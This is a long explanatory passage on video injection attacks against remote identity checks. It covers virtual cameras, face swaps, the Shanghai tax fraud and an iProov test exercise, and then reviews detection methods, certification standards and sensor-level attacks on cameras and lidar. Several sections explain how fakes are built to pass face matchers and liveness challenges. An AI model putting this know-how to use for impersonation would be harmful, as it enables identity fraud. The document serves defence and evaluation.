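An attacker can insert fake video into the camera feed. An identity app asks the operating system for a camera and receives a series of images, rather than reading the camera's sensor directly. A virtual camera is a program that presents itself as a camera and supplies images from a file or another program. Many people use one in video calls to change their background. An attacker can also use a capture card, a device that feeds outside video into a computer as if it came from a webcam, or run the app on an emulator, a program that imitates an entire phone.

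The second point is inside the app or the device. The camera takes genuine pictures, but the attacker's code intercepts and replaces them before the app processes them. *Living a Lie* (2024) reports a scan of 18,096 mobile apps that found 802 containing known face recognition libraries, ready-made components that developers build into their own software. More than half of the libraries examined had weak security, which affected about 40% of the apps and allowed cheap identity forgery without deepfakes. In principle, for example, an app might run the liveness check on the phone and send the server only a message that the user has passed. An attacker who can forge that message can skip the video.

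The third point is the connection between the app and the server. Encryption normally stops outsiders from altering data on the way, but it does not protect the bank here because the attacker is the applicant and owns the phone at one end of the connection. They can change the images before the phone encrypts them, or make the phone trust a relay they control.

### Delivery and material

CEN/TS 18099, the European specification on injection attacks, distinguishes the injection attack method, which is how false video enters the system, from the injection attack instrument, which is what the video shows. Carta divides the methods into two groups. The attacker either substitutes a false camera, using a virtual camera or an emulator, or replaces a real camera's images in transit, inside the app or on the connection. He divides the instruments into raw, altered and synthetic data.

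| Material | Examples | Can it follow an unexpected instruction? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | A stolen recording of the victim, replayed whole or edited | Only if the recording happens to show the right movement |
| Altered | A face swap, a face reenactment or a morph | Yes, if a live person controls the movement |
| Synthetic | A generated face that belongs to nobody | Yes, if a live person controls the movement |

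An attacker can combine any delivery method with any material, so a system needs separate defences against each. If a bank blocks every known virtual camera, an attacker can still insert a face swap by intercepting images. A bank that detects face swaps can still be fooled by an unaltered recording of the victim played through a virtual camera.

The same methods work on other parts of the check. An attacker can inject a recording of an identity card, or lay a false portrait or name over the card in the video. Carta adds that injection threatens voice recognition, iris recognition, and fingerprint recognition that uses an ordinary camera.

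### How a face swap works

A face swap begins with live video of the attacker and changes the face in it. The software finds and aligns the face in each frame, much as a face recognition system does. It then generates a new face with the attacker's pose and expression but the victim's identity:

y = G(a(x), e_v)

Here x is the attacker's face in the current frame, and a(x) is a list of numbers describing its pose, expression and lighting. The victim's embedding, e_v, comes from one or more photographs, and G is the network that draws the new face y. During training, a developer can adjust G to minimise

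1 − s(f(y), e_v) + λ‖a(y) − a(x)‖²

where f is a face recognition network, s is cosine similarity and λ sets the weight of the second part. The first part, 1 − s, falls as the new face becomes more like the victim's. The second part falls as its expression and pose become more like the attacker's. A network trained in this way has learned to produce faces that score highly in a face comparison. Its output may therefore exceed the match threshold even if a person would notice something odd about it.

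The software then blends the new face into the original frame:

output = M × y + (1 − M) × x

M is 1 in the middle of the face, 0 outside it and between 0 and 1 along the edge. If the generated skin has a brightness of 0.7 and the attacker's skin 0.5, a pixel with M = 0.5 gets a brightness of 0.6, which softens the boundary. The hair, ears, neck and room come from the attacker's video.

Face reenactment works in the opposite direction. It starts with a photograph of the victim and makes it move like the attacker. In a simple version, the software follows points on the attacker's face and shifts the corresponding points in the photograph:

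p(t) = p_v + q(t) − q(0)

p_v is the position of a point in the victim's photograph, q(0) is the attacker's matching point at rest, and q(t) is where that point is now. If the attacker's lower lip drops by 8 pixels, so does the victim's. A network then has to invent whatever the photograph did not show, such as teeth or the far side of the head. The hair comes from the victim's photograph, which helps an attacker who looks nothing like the victim, but large head turns are harder to produce convincingly.

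Random instructions stop most prerecorded videos, but either technique can defeat this check because a real person follows the instructions live.

### Keeping up with the conversation

At 30 frames per second, the software has to deliver a new frame every 33 milliseconds, but each frame can take longer than that to produce because a computer can work on several at once. The video can therefore run 300 milliseconds late and still play at 30 frames per second. Sending it from a computer to a phone adds more delay. People take different lengths of time to respond to an instruction, so a short, steady delay may look like an ordinary user's reaction time, but a long or irregular delay is more suspicious.

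The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) examines 17 face-swapping tools that researchers collected from dark-web forums, Telegram and social media between July 2024 and April 2025. Five offered real-time swapping, and three of those could send their output to a virtual camera or something similar. Six had methods for preserving fine facial expressions. Only two had improved blending for poor light, and that blending worked mainly on still or recorded material.

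According to the report's summary, some tools already deliver real-time, high-quality impersonation. However, its findings on face swapping come from the tools' websites and documentation, not from the researchers' own tests, so the figures are the makers' claims. Most of the tools were for entertainment or other creative work.

The report also covers eight injection tools, three of them free and the rest costing about $10 to $3,000. Three of the eight could carry live video, while others relied on material prepared in advance. Most struggled to keep in time with random instructions. Some got past identity checks run in a web browser, but the tools generally failed against apps with built-in integrity checks. The researchers did not test them against every commercial system, and the tools and apps may have changed since.

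Criminals can also buy a tool that carries out the whole process. In October 2024, according to MITRE, researchers at the security company Cato Networks identified one that makes a false identity document and a selfie video with the same face, then replaces the camera feed with the video. MITRE classes this as an incident, but its record includes no figures for accounts opened or money stolen.

### Nothing for a spoof detector to find

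Carta explains that playing the same fake video on a tablet held up to the phone is a poor choice for an attacker, because filming a screen lowers the picture quality and good liveness checks now detect screens easily. Injection avoids both problems.

An injected recording of the account holder has none of the marks that paper, screens and masks leave in an image. It shows a bare, living face filmed by a real camera, so a detector built for presentation attacks will classify it as genuine. The recording is false because of where it came from and when it was made, and the detector checks neither.

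A face swap also preserves many of the features that such a detector checks. The attacker's head is solid, so the ears disappear and reappear naturally as it turns, and the lighting on the neck and room is real. Only the face region is computer-generated. A low APCER for photographs and masks therefore gives a bank little reason to expect a low APCER for injected video. If the service also used a depth sensor, the attacker would have to supply matching depth data. The next section covers detectors that check the origin of the video or look for computer-generated faces.

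### The Shanghai tax fraud

In 2018 two people in China began a fraud that depended on deceiving a government face recognition service. They bought identity details and high-definition face photographs on an online black market and used the details to register accounts in the Shanghai local government's tax system. A security team at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, reported the case to MITRE.

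They also bought cheap, modified phones and software that turned a still photograph into a video, adding effects such as blinking. When the tax system required a live face scan, the phone sent the prepared video instead of live footage from its camera. The system accepted the video and gave them access under the victims' identities. The pair had created a shell company, and they used the tax system to send invoices to its supposed clients.

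The face comparison probably worked correctly, since the video was made from the victim's own photograph. The system failed because it treated the incoming images as evidence that somebody was there. Blinking distinguishes a person from a printed photograph, but software can add a blink to any portrait. The system also did not detect that the images had not come from the phone's camera. MITRE's record does not describe what instructions, if any, the system gave users. A video prepared in advance could have followed random instructions only by luck, which suggests that the system gave none or that the attackers could predict them.

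MITRE's catalogue says the pair fraudulently collected $77 million. An earlier MITRE fact sheet (2023) describes "losses of over $77 million" from an attack on a foreign tax authority's face recognition system. The two figures could measure different things, because the face value of a false invoice may exceed what anybody paid or lost. Neither account says how the sum was calculated or how many stolen identities the pair used.

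### An identity check defeated by a supplier's own team

The second case in MITRE's catalogue was an exercise in which the attackers were security testers at iProov, a British company that sells identity verification. MITRE dates the exercise to 2024 and added it to the catalogue in November 2025.

The team gathered a victim's personal details and high-quality photographs of their face from online sources. They used a desktop program to swap the victim's face onto live video of a tester, then sent the result to a phone, where an app substituted it for the camera's picture. They then registered with a financial services app in the victim's name. The financial app processed the fake video as live camera footage, and the video passed both the liveness check and the face recognition.

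The check failed because the app relied on the phone to supply pictures from its own camera and treated natural movement as a sign that the face was real. Unlike the prepared videos in Shanghai, the tester could move on request. The phone's operating system was also unmodified, so a test for modified phones would have found nothing wrong.

The published accounts differ on some points. MITRE says the team authenticated under the victim's identity, while iProov (2025) says its lead tester used a fictitious one. Mitchell (2025), in the trade article *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*, describes a simulated session in a test environment, which MITRE's record does not mention. MITRE does not name the app or say how many attempts the team made, so the exercise shows that the attack can work but not how often it does.

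iProov presents the publication as "independent, third-party validation" of the weakness. But the record names iProov's own team as the attackers and lists no outside group that repeated the work. The company also singles out active liveness checks as particularly vulnerable, whereas MITRE's record says the attack can evade passive and active checks alike. The individual steps are plausible, and the Shanghai fraud had already shown that a false camera feed could succeed. The exercise is much weaker evidence that one supplier's approach is safer than another's.

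### How common injection is

Most published figures on how often these attacks happen are percentage increases. Carta cites a 200% rise in 2023, reported by the research company Gartner, and a 783% rise in 2024, reported by iProov. The World Economic Forum repeats iProov's figure and adds an 88% rise in 2025, reported by Jumio, which also sells identity verification. Neither Carta nor the World Economic Forum gives the number of attacks behind any of these percentages.

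A 783% rise means the new count is 8.83 times the old one, which could be an increase from 100 attacks to 883 or from 100,000 to 883,000. If a supplier carried out ten million checks that year, the first would mean about one attack in 11,000 checks and the second about one in 11, and a bank would respond very differently to those two rates.

Even the count itself depends on more than what attackers do. A supplier can count only the attacks it detects:

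counted attacks = n × r × d

n is the number of checks, r is the share that are attacks, and d is the share of those attacks that the supplier detects. Suppose a supplier triples its business and improves its detection from 30% to 90%. It will count nine times as many attacks, a rise of 800%, even if r has not changed at all. Nothing in the published figures shows that this explains iProov's rise, but a percentage alone cannot rule it out. A single person who runs an automated attack a thousand times can also add a thousand attempts to the total.

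iProov and Jumio both sell protection against the attacks they count, and their figures cover only their own customers. Multiplying iProov's rise for 2024 by Jumio's for 2025 would be a mistake, because the two companies have different customers and may define an attack differently. Still, suppliers see far more identity checks than anyone else, and an increase would make sense as face-swapping software gets cheaper.

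Sources disagree on whether injection attacks are more common than presentation attacks. Biometric Update's *Video injection attacks* says they are five times as common, and that attacks on mobile platforms have risen by 149%. In January 2026, the World Economic Forum still referred to the "dominance of presentation attacks". It expects injection to grow as more services adopt active liveness checks, which make photographs and screens less useful. Both descriptions could be accurate if they refer to different services. A supplier that detects injection well but misses masks would also overstate injection's share.

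None of these figures comes from police or court records, which would also be incomplete because they contain only frauds that somebody discovered and reported. A bank may find out that an account is fraudulent months after it opened, when the selfie video no longer exists and nobody can tell whether the applicant used a mask, a face swap or a forged document. The California conviction is well documented, but it involved wigs and fake licences. The suppliers' figures also do not separate successful attacks from failed ones, although a bank loses money only when an attack succeeds.

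A more useful estimate would start with sessions the system accepted. Suppose a supplier accepts a million applicants a year and has investigators re-examine a random 10,000 of them. If they find three injected videos, the best estimate is about 300 missed attacks among the million. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 60 to 880, and the estimate would still leave out any fakes that deceived the investigators.

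## Detecting fake video in identity checks

A bank can look for injected video by testing whether a physical camera is sending the images or whether the images show a real face being filmed live. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), the first working draft of the international standard, recommends doing both, so that an attacker needs a way to inject video as well as a convincing fake.

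### Telling a camera from a program

A web page cannot inspect a camera, but it can request different camera settings through the browser, such as taller images or more frames per second. A physical camera usually needs time to reconfigure its hardware, while a virtual camera makes the change in software, often much faster, and sometimes reports a change that it has not made.

Kurmankhojayev and colleagues built their detector on these differences. In each session, their web page made a series of requests, some for picture sizes that no ordinary camera offers. It recorded each request, what the browser reported, the actual picture size and how long the change took. The detector uses only these measurements and does not analyze the face.

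The researchers compare two sessions on the same operating system and browser, one with a real camera and one with a virtual one. The real camera took more than 50 times as long to respond to four of the six requests, but was almost as fast as the virtual camera on the other two. Because a single response is weak evidence, the researchers trained a model on all the measurements together. They ignored the camera's name because it identified the software in only about a quarter of the attacks. In many of the others, the camera had a harmless name such as "front" or "back".

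Their 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks are unevenly spread across operating systems. Linux computers account for 225 attacks and only nine genuine sessions, while Android accounts for 1,066 attacks and 23,069 genuine sessions. Cameras respond differently on different operating systems, so the model may partly have learned to recognise Linux. Separate error rates for each system would show whether it did, but the researchers report only overall rates.

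### What the error rates mean for a bank

The table applies those overall rates to 10,000 sessions, of which 100 are attacks.

| APCER | BPCER | Attacks stopped | Genuine users rejected | Share of alarms that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% | 90 | 1,445 | 5.9% |
| 1% | 68.3% | 99 | 6,762 | 1.4% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% | about 100 | 9,078 | 1.1% |

At the strictest setting, 1.1% of alarms are attacks, compared with 1% of all sessions, so an alarm is almost no evidence of an attack. Even the mildest setting rejects one genuine user in seven. These results are hard to reconcile with the researchers' claim that the detector could screen sessions without much effect on users.

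The paper's better argument is that a bank can run the detector at the mild setting as one of several layers. How well this works depends on how the bank combines them. Suppose a second detector misses 10% of attacks and rejects 5% of genuine users, and its errors are independent of the first detector's.

- If the bank rejects anyone who fails either test, it stops 99 of the 100 attacks but rejects 1,868 genuine users.
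- If it uses the second test only on people who fail the first, it rejects just 72 genuine users but stops only 81 attacks.

The second arrangement is much easier on customers, but the ten attacks that pass the first test never face the second.

The detector also covers only virtual cameras, not video that an attacker substitutes inside the app or on the connection to the server. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues accept that an attacker could falsify the camera's responses but think this would take more expertise and effort than it is worth. That may be true for a fraudster opening one account, but a developer can do the work once and sell the result to many fraudsters.

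### Checking the phone as well

A phone app can usually check more than a web page can. It can look for signs that somebody has modified the operating system or is running the app on an emulator. In Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026), Chris Allgrove of the British test laboratory Ingenium says emulators mostly fail against injection detection. Some phones can also sign a statement about their own hardware and software, which a later section examines.

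Motion sensors provide another test. A hand-held phone is never quite still, and each small turn shifts the background in the picture by about

shift = F × θ

where F is the camera's focal length measured in pixels and θ is the angle in radians. With F = 1,000, a turn of 0.01 radians, or about half a degree, moves the background by ten pixels. The app can compare the turns that the sensor recorded with the shifts in the video. In an injected video, the background moves with whatever camera originally filmed it, so the two records disagree unless the attacker also falsifies the sensor data or adjusts the video to fit.

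The Slovak company Innovatrics uses a method that links physical measurements from the phone to the pixels in the image, according to Biometric Update's *IAD procurement, testing and deployment criteria clarified by expert panel*. The method has little usable data when the phone rests on a stand or the wall behind the user is blank.

### Deepfake detectors

A deepfake detector examines images for marks that face-generating software leaves. A face swap may have a faint edge where the new face meets the old one, or unusual blur around the mouth and eyes. Many generators build a large picture by repeatedly enlarging a small one, which can leave a regular pattern too faint for people to see. In a video, the skin texture may flicker from frame to frame because the software generates each frame separately.

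Like spoof and morph detectors, a deepfake detector may miss fakes unlike those in its training data. For example, a new program that enlarges its pictures differently leaves a different pattern, and the detector may accept its output even when a person would notice something wrong. Training the detector on artificial blending flaws, as the Ljubljana team did for morphs, can make it less dependent on any one program.

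Phones compress video before sending it, which makes fakes harder to detect because fine patterns are lost first. Many phones also smooth skin and sharpen eyes automatically, which can make a genuine face look processed. A detector that does well on high-quality files may therefore miss more fakes and wrongly flag more genuine faces on a bank's actual video.

Stephanie Schuckers, a biometrics researcher at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, told the 2026 conference that most fakes in the benchmark collections developers use for training and testing did not match the person they were supposed to imitate. Biometric Update reports that her laboratory's examples of face-swapping apps also varied widely. Every frame from one app matched the target, but no frame from another did, even though its output looked convincing at a glance.

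A fake that does not match the victim would fail the face comparison anyway, so catching it adds no protection. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 face swaps and only 200 match their victims. A detector that catches 100 of those 200 and 790 of the other 800 has an overall detection rate of 89%, but it catches only 50% of the fakes that could open an account. A bank should ask for the detection rate on fakes that match their victims.

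There is no agreed way to report such results yet. ISO/IEC's proposal for a separate standard, 26655 *Biometric deepfake attack detection*, is meant to make them comparable.

Deepfake detection and injection detection overlap only partly. An attacker can play a deepfake on a screen in front of a genuine camera, which is a presentation attack, not an injection. An attacker can also inject an unaltered recording, which a deepfake detector will miss because the video contains no manipulation.

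### Random light and reflections in the eye

Since a live face swap can follow instructions to move or speak, some checks use changing light instead. Light is harder to imitate because it affects the whole face immediately. A typical check works as follows:

1. The bank's server chooses a random sequence of colours and sends it to the phone in encrypted form.
2. The phone's screen shows the colours one after another while the camera films the user.
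3. Each colour adds slightly to the light on the face.
4. The server checks whether the skin in the video changed colour in the same order and at the right times.

If the room provides light A and the screen adds light L, the brightness of the skin rises by a factor of

1 + L / A

Skin colour cancels out of this ratio, although the measurement is noisier when the face reflects less light. A screen that adds 30 lux in a room lit at 300 lux brightens the face by 10%, but the effect almost disappears in daylight, as it does with projected patterns. Four colours and six flashes give 4⁶ = 4,096 possible sequences, so a video prepared in advance has almost no chance of showing the right one.

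A live face swap is a harder test because the attacker's screen lights the attacker's real face. The swapping software may copy enough of that lighting onto the victim's face to pass the check.

Schuckers described a version in which the screen shows random shapes and the camera records their reflections in the user's eyes. A deepfake would have to show the right reflection each time the shape changes, without knowing the next shape in advance. She said this "really raises the bar" for attackers, but the report of her talk gives no error rates.

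The front of the eye acts as a small curved mirror with a focal length of about 4 mm. A shape 60 mm wide on a screen 300 mm away produces a reflection about 0.8 mm wide:

60 × 4 / (300 + 4) ≈ 0.8

The method needs a sharp picture taken from close up. At 10 pixels per millimetre of face, the reflection is eight pixels across, enough to tell a circle from a cross, but at 3 pixels per millimetre it is only two or three pixels across and the shape is lost. Glasses can also add their own reflections.

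The small size also makes the attack harder. Face-swapping networks learn to reproduce identity and expression, and a few pixels in each eye have little effect on their training. To pass, the attacker has to identify each new shape, draw it correctly in both eyes as the head moves, and deliver the frame on time.

The timing of the reflections matters as much as their shapes. Suppose each shape stays on the screen for 250 milliseconds and the fake video runs 300 milliseconds late. The eyes will always show an earlier shape than the screen does. The late video passes if the server checks only the order of the shapes, but checking the timing as well reveals the delay, since a real reflection involves no reaction time. The server cannot set a very tight limit on the delay, however, because internet connections cause delays too and the attacker controls the phone's clock.

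The app can also send random instructions to the camera. In an example from ISO/IEC, the server chooses a pattern of focus changes, so that the face blurs and sharpens at particular moments. Other challenges exploit known weaknesses of face swaps. When a hand passes in front of the face, for example, face-swap software often makes visible mistakes in separating the hand from the face.

For spoken or physical instructions, the draft suggests having more than a hundred possible orders. Five different movements are enough, since they can be arranged in 120 orders (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). This protects only against complete videos prepared in advance. An attacker who can join clips quickly enough needs only five, one for each movement, so the check then depends on detecting the joins.

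### Human reviewers

Some services have a person review the video, either in every case or only when the software gives a low score. Others hold a live video call. ISO/IEC considers an operator particularly useful when they can ask unexpected questions or set challenges, because the attacker then has to fool both the software and a person in real time.

Having staff watch the video is much less dependable. In *Your liveness check passed. Was there ever a camera?*, Haider, who works for an identity verification company, calls it unfair and unreliable to ask staff to spot a deepfake by eye, but he gives no measurements. Robertson's experiments with morphs also suggest that people are unreliable at this, but they used still photographs, and fakes may be easier or harder to spot when the face is moving.

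Haider recommends giving reviewers a script. They should check whether the software raised a warning about the device or camera, and whether the applicant's details are consistent. If doubts remain, they can ask for a new video on another device, call an independently verified phone number, or invite the applicant to a branch. He cites a November 2024 alert from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency, which lists the use of a third-party webcam program during a live check as a warning sign, although a single such sign does not prove fraud.

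Reviewing alarms also takes a lot of staff time. Staff would need about 77 hours to review all 1,535 of the virtual-camera detector's alarms from the 10,000 sessions, at three minutes each. Only one alarm in 17 would be an attack, so reviewers could easily become careless.

### How laboratories test injection detection

Laboratories now test products against the European specification, CEN/TS 18099. It must be bought, but ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), the draft that launched the international project, has nearly the same chapters and describes the method in full. The 2025 draft keeps the same three levels.

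| Level | Minimum attacks | Working time | The product must resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None, only a statement that the product meets the requirements | Self-assessment, or 2 to 3 days at a laboratory | Attacks rated below 20 points |
| Substantial | 10 kinds of fake material, 2 delivery methods | 25 person-days | Attacks rated below 40 points |
| High | 15 kinds of fake material, 3 delivery methods | At least 30 person-days | Rated attacks of any difficulty that a laboratory considers practical |

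The laboratory begins with a document listing the threats the product should withstand. At the two higher levels, it must also try some attacks that the document does not list. It then looks for a delivery method that works, starting with the simplest fake material.

One successful attack identifies a vulnerability. The laboratory then has to repeat the attack at least once under realistic conditions, without the special advantages it had during development, such as access to secret documents. This is stricter than measuring an average APCER, because an attack that works only twice in a hundred tries still counts.

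The product must also accept genuine users. The laboratory runs at least 300 genuine transactions, and ISO/IEC recommends that the product reject no more than 15% of them. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues' detector would just meet that limit at its mildest setting, but it would probably fail the attack half of the test because it lets through 10% of attacks at that setting.

### Rating the difficulty of an attack

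When the laboratory can repeat a successful attack, it rates how difficult the attack was. It gives points for seven factors, once for finding the attack and once for repeating it. The example below is invented but uses the points in the drafts.

| Factor | The attacker's situation | Finding | Repeating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 days, then 2 days | 6 | 4 |
| Expertise | One expert | 5 | 4 |
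| Knowledge of the product | Restricted documents, then none | 2 | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 2 | 4 |
| Access to the product | Moderately difficult | 2 | 2 |
| Access to the victim's face | Easy | 0 | 0 |
| Human oversight | Brief and remote | 2 | 3 |
| Total | | 19 | 17 |

The total is 36 points, so a product that this attack defeated would fail at the Substantial level. If the attack needed experts in two unrelated fields, it would score two more points in each column, for a total of 40. The same product would then pass, and the laboratory would record the attack as a residual risk. A product can therefore be certified at this level even though the laboratory has defeated it.

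Ratings can also fall over time. If somebody packages the 40-point attack as a program that anyone can use, the 13 points for expertise disappear and the total drops to 27. In *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a sponsored article in Biometric Update, David Yambay of the laboratory iBeta presents this as an advantage because the method adjusts as attacks become easier. This helps only if somebody repeats the test, since an old certificate still shows the old rating.

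### Standards and rules

ISO/IEC's web page, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, lists the international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, as a working draft whose comment period has closed. National standards bodies approved the project in a vote that closed in December 2024, and the first working draft appeared in April 2025. The original plan was to publish the standard in July 2027. Allgrove expects it to take almost two more years to mature, according to Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved* (2026). One proposal under discussion would require every laboratory to try a minimum list of delivery methods.

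The European specification is also provisional. According to iTeh's *Biometric data injection attack detection*, the European standards committee CEN limited its validity to three years from November 2024 and will ask its members after two years whether to make it a full standard.

European rules have made testing a commercial necessity. ETSI TS 119 461, a European specification for verifying identities, requires tests of injection detection and documented results, as Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports. To offer the "Extended" level of identity proofing, a service needs a product certified at the High level, according to Biometric Update's *Innovatrics biometric IAD certified by CLR Labs for High level protection*.

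The Spanish supplier Veridas says that the ETSI document makes testing under CEN/TS 18099 mandatory. Biometric Update's *IAD vendors turn to standards testing as biometric injection attacks grow* reports that Veridas also says few competitors will obtain certificates before new European anti-money-laundering rules take effect on 10 July 2027. Veridas had just received its own certificate, so it benefits if banks believe these claims.

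In the United States, the identity proofing volume of the NIST SP 800-63-4 guidelines, 800-63A, requires independent evaluation of biometrics. The FIDO Alliance has changed version 5.0 of its face verification requirements to match these guidelines more closely, adding test subjects at Level 2 and lowering the limits for false acceptances and false rejections. Those changes concern accuracy, but Haider says the published requirements also address injection, without obliging an independent laboratory to carry out injection attacks. According to Allgrove, FIDO has separately added injection requirements to its certification of biometric components. FIDO certificates may therefore reflect different injection requirements depending on the programme.

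### What a passed test shows

A pass shows that a competent team failed to find a sufficiently easy attack within the time available. Suppose a product has a weakness that a team would need 60 person-days to find on average, with the same chance of success each day. The probability of missing it in D days is

P(missed) = e^(−D/60)

The probability is 66% for 25 days, the working time at the Substantial level, and 61% for 30 days. The real figures would be higher because those days also include preparing the fake material and writing the report. Criminals have no such time limit. Allgrove mentions an online community of 45,000 users for injection attacks, and once any of them finds a method, the others can copy it.

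Innovatrics has published results from two kinds of test. In the first, the security company Citadelo tried for 16 days to inject video without access to the source code or internal documents, and failed, according to Biometric Update's *Innovatrics strengthens biometric defenses with PAD, injection attack validation*. This is useful evidence that the system can resist an outsider who has about two weeks, but in the example above, a 16-day test would miss the weakness 77% of the time.

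The second was a High-level evaluation by the French laboratory CLR Labs. No attack succeeded, and the product rejected 1.3% of genuine users. If the laboratory ran the minimum of 300 genuine transactions, four were rejected, and the 95% confidence interval for the rejection rate is about 0.4% to 3.4%.

A product can also pass without having its deepfake detection tested. If the laboratory cannot find a way to inject video in the allotted time, the drafts allow it to stop without creating the fake material. The result then shows that the product can keep false video out, but not whether it would recognise a face swap that got in. Someone who later finds a new way to inject video may face an untested detector.

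The specification also does not cover the quality of the cryptography, or masks and printed photographs, which need their own test. The High-level certificate for Innovatrics covers its software for Apple's iOS, but Allgrove says most injection attacks target Android devices.

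## False signals in cameras, lidar and satellite positioning

Checks for injected video test whether the images come from a real camera. An attacker can get a false picture past these checks by disturbing the light or electrical signals from which a real camera makes its image, without replacing the camera or altering its software. Lidar and satellite receivers have a similar weakness, because anyone nearby can send the kind of light or radio waves they measure.

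### Light on a sensor that reads row by row

Most inexpensive cameras have a rolling shutter, which means that the sensor exposes and reads its rows of pixels one after another. If a lamp flickers too fast for people to notice, it is on for some rows and off for others, and leaves bands across the picture. Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Perturbations*, treat the picture as the sum of the ordinary scene and the attacker's light, which varies from row to row. One flash produces a band of roughly

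rows = (exposure time + flash time) / delay between rows

If the rows start 20 microseconds apart, each row is exposed for 100 microseconds and the flash lasts 400 microseconds, the band is about 25 rows high. The camera needs longer exposures in dim surroundings. With a 20-millisecond exposure, the same flash would affect about 1,020 rows, nearly the full height of a high-definition picture, so the attacker could no longer produce fine bands.

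Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021), in *They See Me Rollin'*, produced such bands in seven cameras with a modulated laser. They then laid recorded bands over road and surveillance videos. The best settings hid up to 75% of the objects that one detection network had previously found. This simulation did not reproduce how a camera might adjust its exposure during an attack. The attacker in their scenario also cannot see the camera's picture, so the bands fall at random heights and the attacker cannot target a particular object.

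Blinding a camera with a bright light is easy to detect because the picture changes so much. In one comparison, a measure of change between frames, set to give no false alarms, detected every blinding attack but only 6.55% of the rolling-shutter attacks, which add bands to the image. A small addition to the detection network classified at least 98.8% of frames correctly, although the researchers trained and tested it on bands from the same camera. A global shutter prevents the bands by exposing all rows at once, but sensors with one cost more and an attacker can still dazzle them.

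An attacker can also shine light on the object instead of the camera. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes shining a flickering light on a road sign, which then looks normal to a driver but striped to a car's camera. The stripes must cause the same misreading in enough consecutive frames. If the flicker and the shutter aren't synchronized, the stripes move down the sign and the reading keeps changing. Randomly varying the time between frames should therefore make this attack harder.

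### Interference with the camera's cable

The wires between an image sensor and its processor can pick up radio waves like an aerial. *GlitchHiker* (Jiang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) explains how a brief burst of interference on these wires can change the colours in much of a picture.

A colour sensor has a filter over each pixel. In one row the filters alternate between blue and green, and in the next between green and red. The processor works out which colour each number represents from its position. On the researchers' main test device, the following happened:

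1. Interference corrupted one row on its way to the processor.
2. The receiving chip detected the error and discarded the row.
3. The next row took its place, so the processor read green values as red or blue, and red and blue values as green.
4. The rest of the picture turned purple, until the loss of another row restored the correct order.

The result is a purple stripe between the two missing rows. If two neighbouring rows disappear together, the colours stay in order. The error check on this device worked correctly, but closing the gap caused the damage. A processor that filled the gap with a copy of an earlier row of the same type would keep the colours correct.

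Jiang and colleagues produced stripes in all eight cameras they tested, which were development kits, dashboard cameras, a network camera, an access control terminal and a phone. For the detection tests, they displayed 100 street scenes to three of the cameras and 100 pictures of people to another three, with one stripe in each picture. The table shows the average share of pictures affected.

| Detector | Any change | Object or face hidden | False one created | Object mistaken for another |
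|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v3 (objects) | 82.7% | 69.4% | 41.4% | 16.5% |
| YOLO v4 (objects) | 85.7% | 69.4% | 50.9% | 23.4% |
| YOLO v5 (objects) | 93.4% | 78.5% | 67.4% | 28.9% |
| Faster R-CNN (objects) | 98.5% | 91.5% | 80.4% | 42.4% |
| Facenet (faces) | 80.4% | 64.7% | 15.7% | not tested |
| RetinaFace (faces) | 76.3% | 62.1% | 14.3% | not tested |

These rates overstate an attacker's ability to affect a chosen object, because one change anywhere in the picture counts as a success. If each picture contains ten objects and the stripe has an independent 20% chance of affecting each object, the attack counts as a success in 89% of pictures (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The researchers also hid, created and altered chosen objects, but they present only a few examples, from ideal conditions.

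The main practical obstacle is the short range, which was 15 to 82 millimetres with the ordinary equipment and just over 30 centimetres with a directional antenna. An attacker would therefore probably have to attach a device to the camera beforehand, for instance while the car is being serviced. The researchers built such a device for less than $40, fixed it to a dashboard camera in a vehicle, and again made objects disappear, appear and change.

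Jiang and colleagues call shielding the image cable the first and most effective defence, but the shielding in the products they tested was not good enough. Error checks help only if the interference arrives after the sensor has turned its voltages into numbers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, interfered with the earlier, analogue stage, so a checksum would not detect the attack because it would be calculated from numbers that were already false.

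Many image sensors have a few columns of covered pixels that should always be dark, which the camera uses to set its black level. In *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use these pixels to detect attacks, since electromagnetic interference makes them brighter and more variable. On the main sensor tested, the method missed 2.7% of attacked frames and wrongly flagged 2.7% of normal ones. On three other sensors, the two rates were also equal to each other, ranging from 0.9% to 4.2%. The researchers had no access to the sensors' own black pixels, so they covered ordinary pixels instead.

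At 30 frames per second, a false alarm rate of 2.7% produces nearly one false alarm every second, so the camera should react only after several suspicious frames. Zhang and colleagues also calculate that the chance of missing 30 attacked frames in a row is 0.027³⁰, or practically zero, but this assumes that the errors are independent. That is unlikely, since an attack that barely affects the black pixels may escape detection in every frame.

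### Replacing the stream from a network camera

A security camera often sends its video over a building's network to a recorder. If the stream is unencrypted and the recorder does not verify its source, an attacker on that network could in principle block the camera and send earlier footage of an empty corridor instead. A timestamp in the corner of the picture does little to expose the replay, because the attacker can replace it with a false one.

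Encryption with authentication at both ends stops an outsider from replacing the video stream, unless the outsider has obtained the camera's keys. The owner can also switch a lamp on and off at random times and check that the video shows the changes. Signed video, covered in a later section, can protect recordings after they leave the camera.

### False echoes in lidar

A lidar fires a laser pulse and measures the time t until the reflection returns. The distance to the object is

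d = ct / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 0.3 metres per nanosecond. The division by two is necessary because the light travels out and back. A false echo that arrives 67 nanoseconds after the pulse was fired appears as a point 10 metres away (0.3 × 67 / 2 = 10.05).

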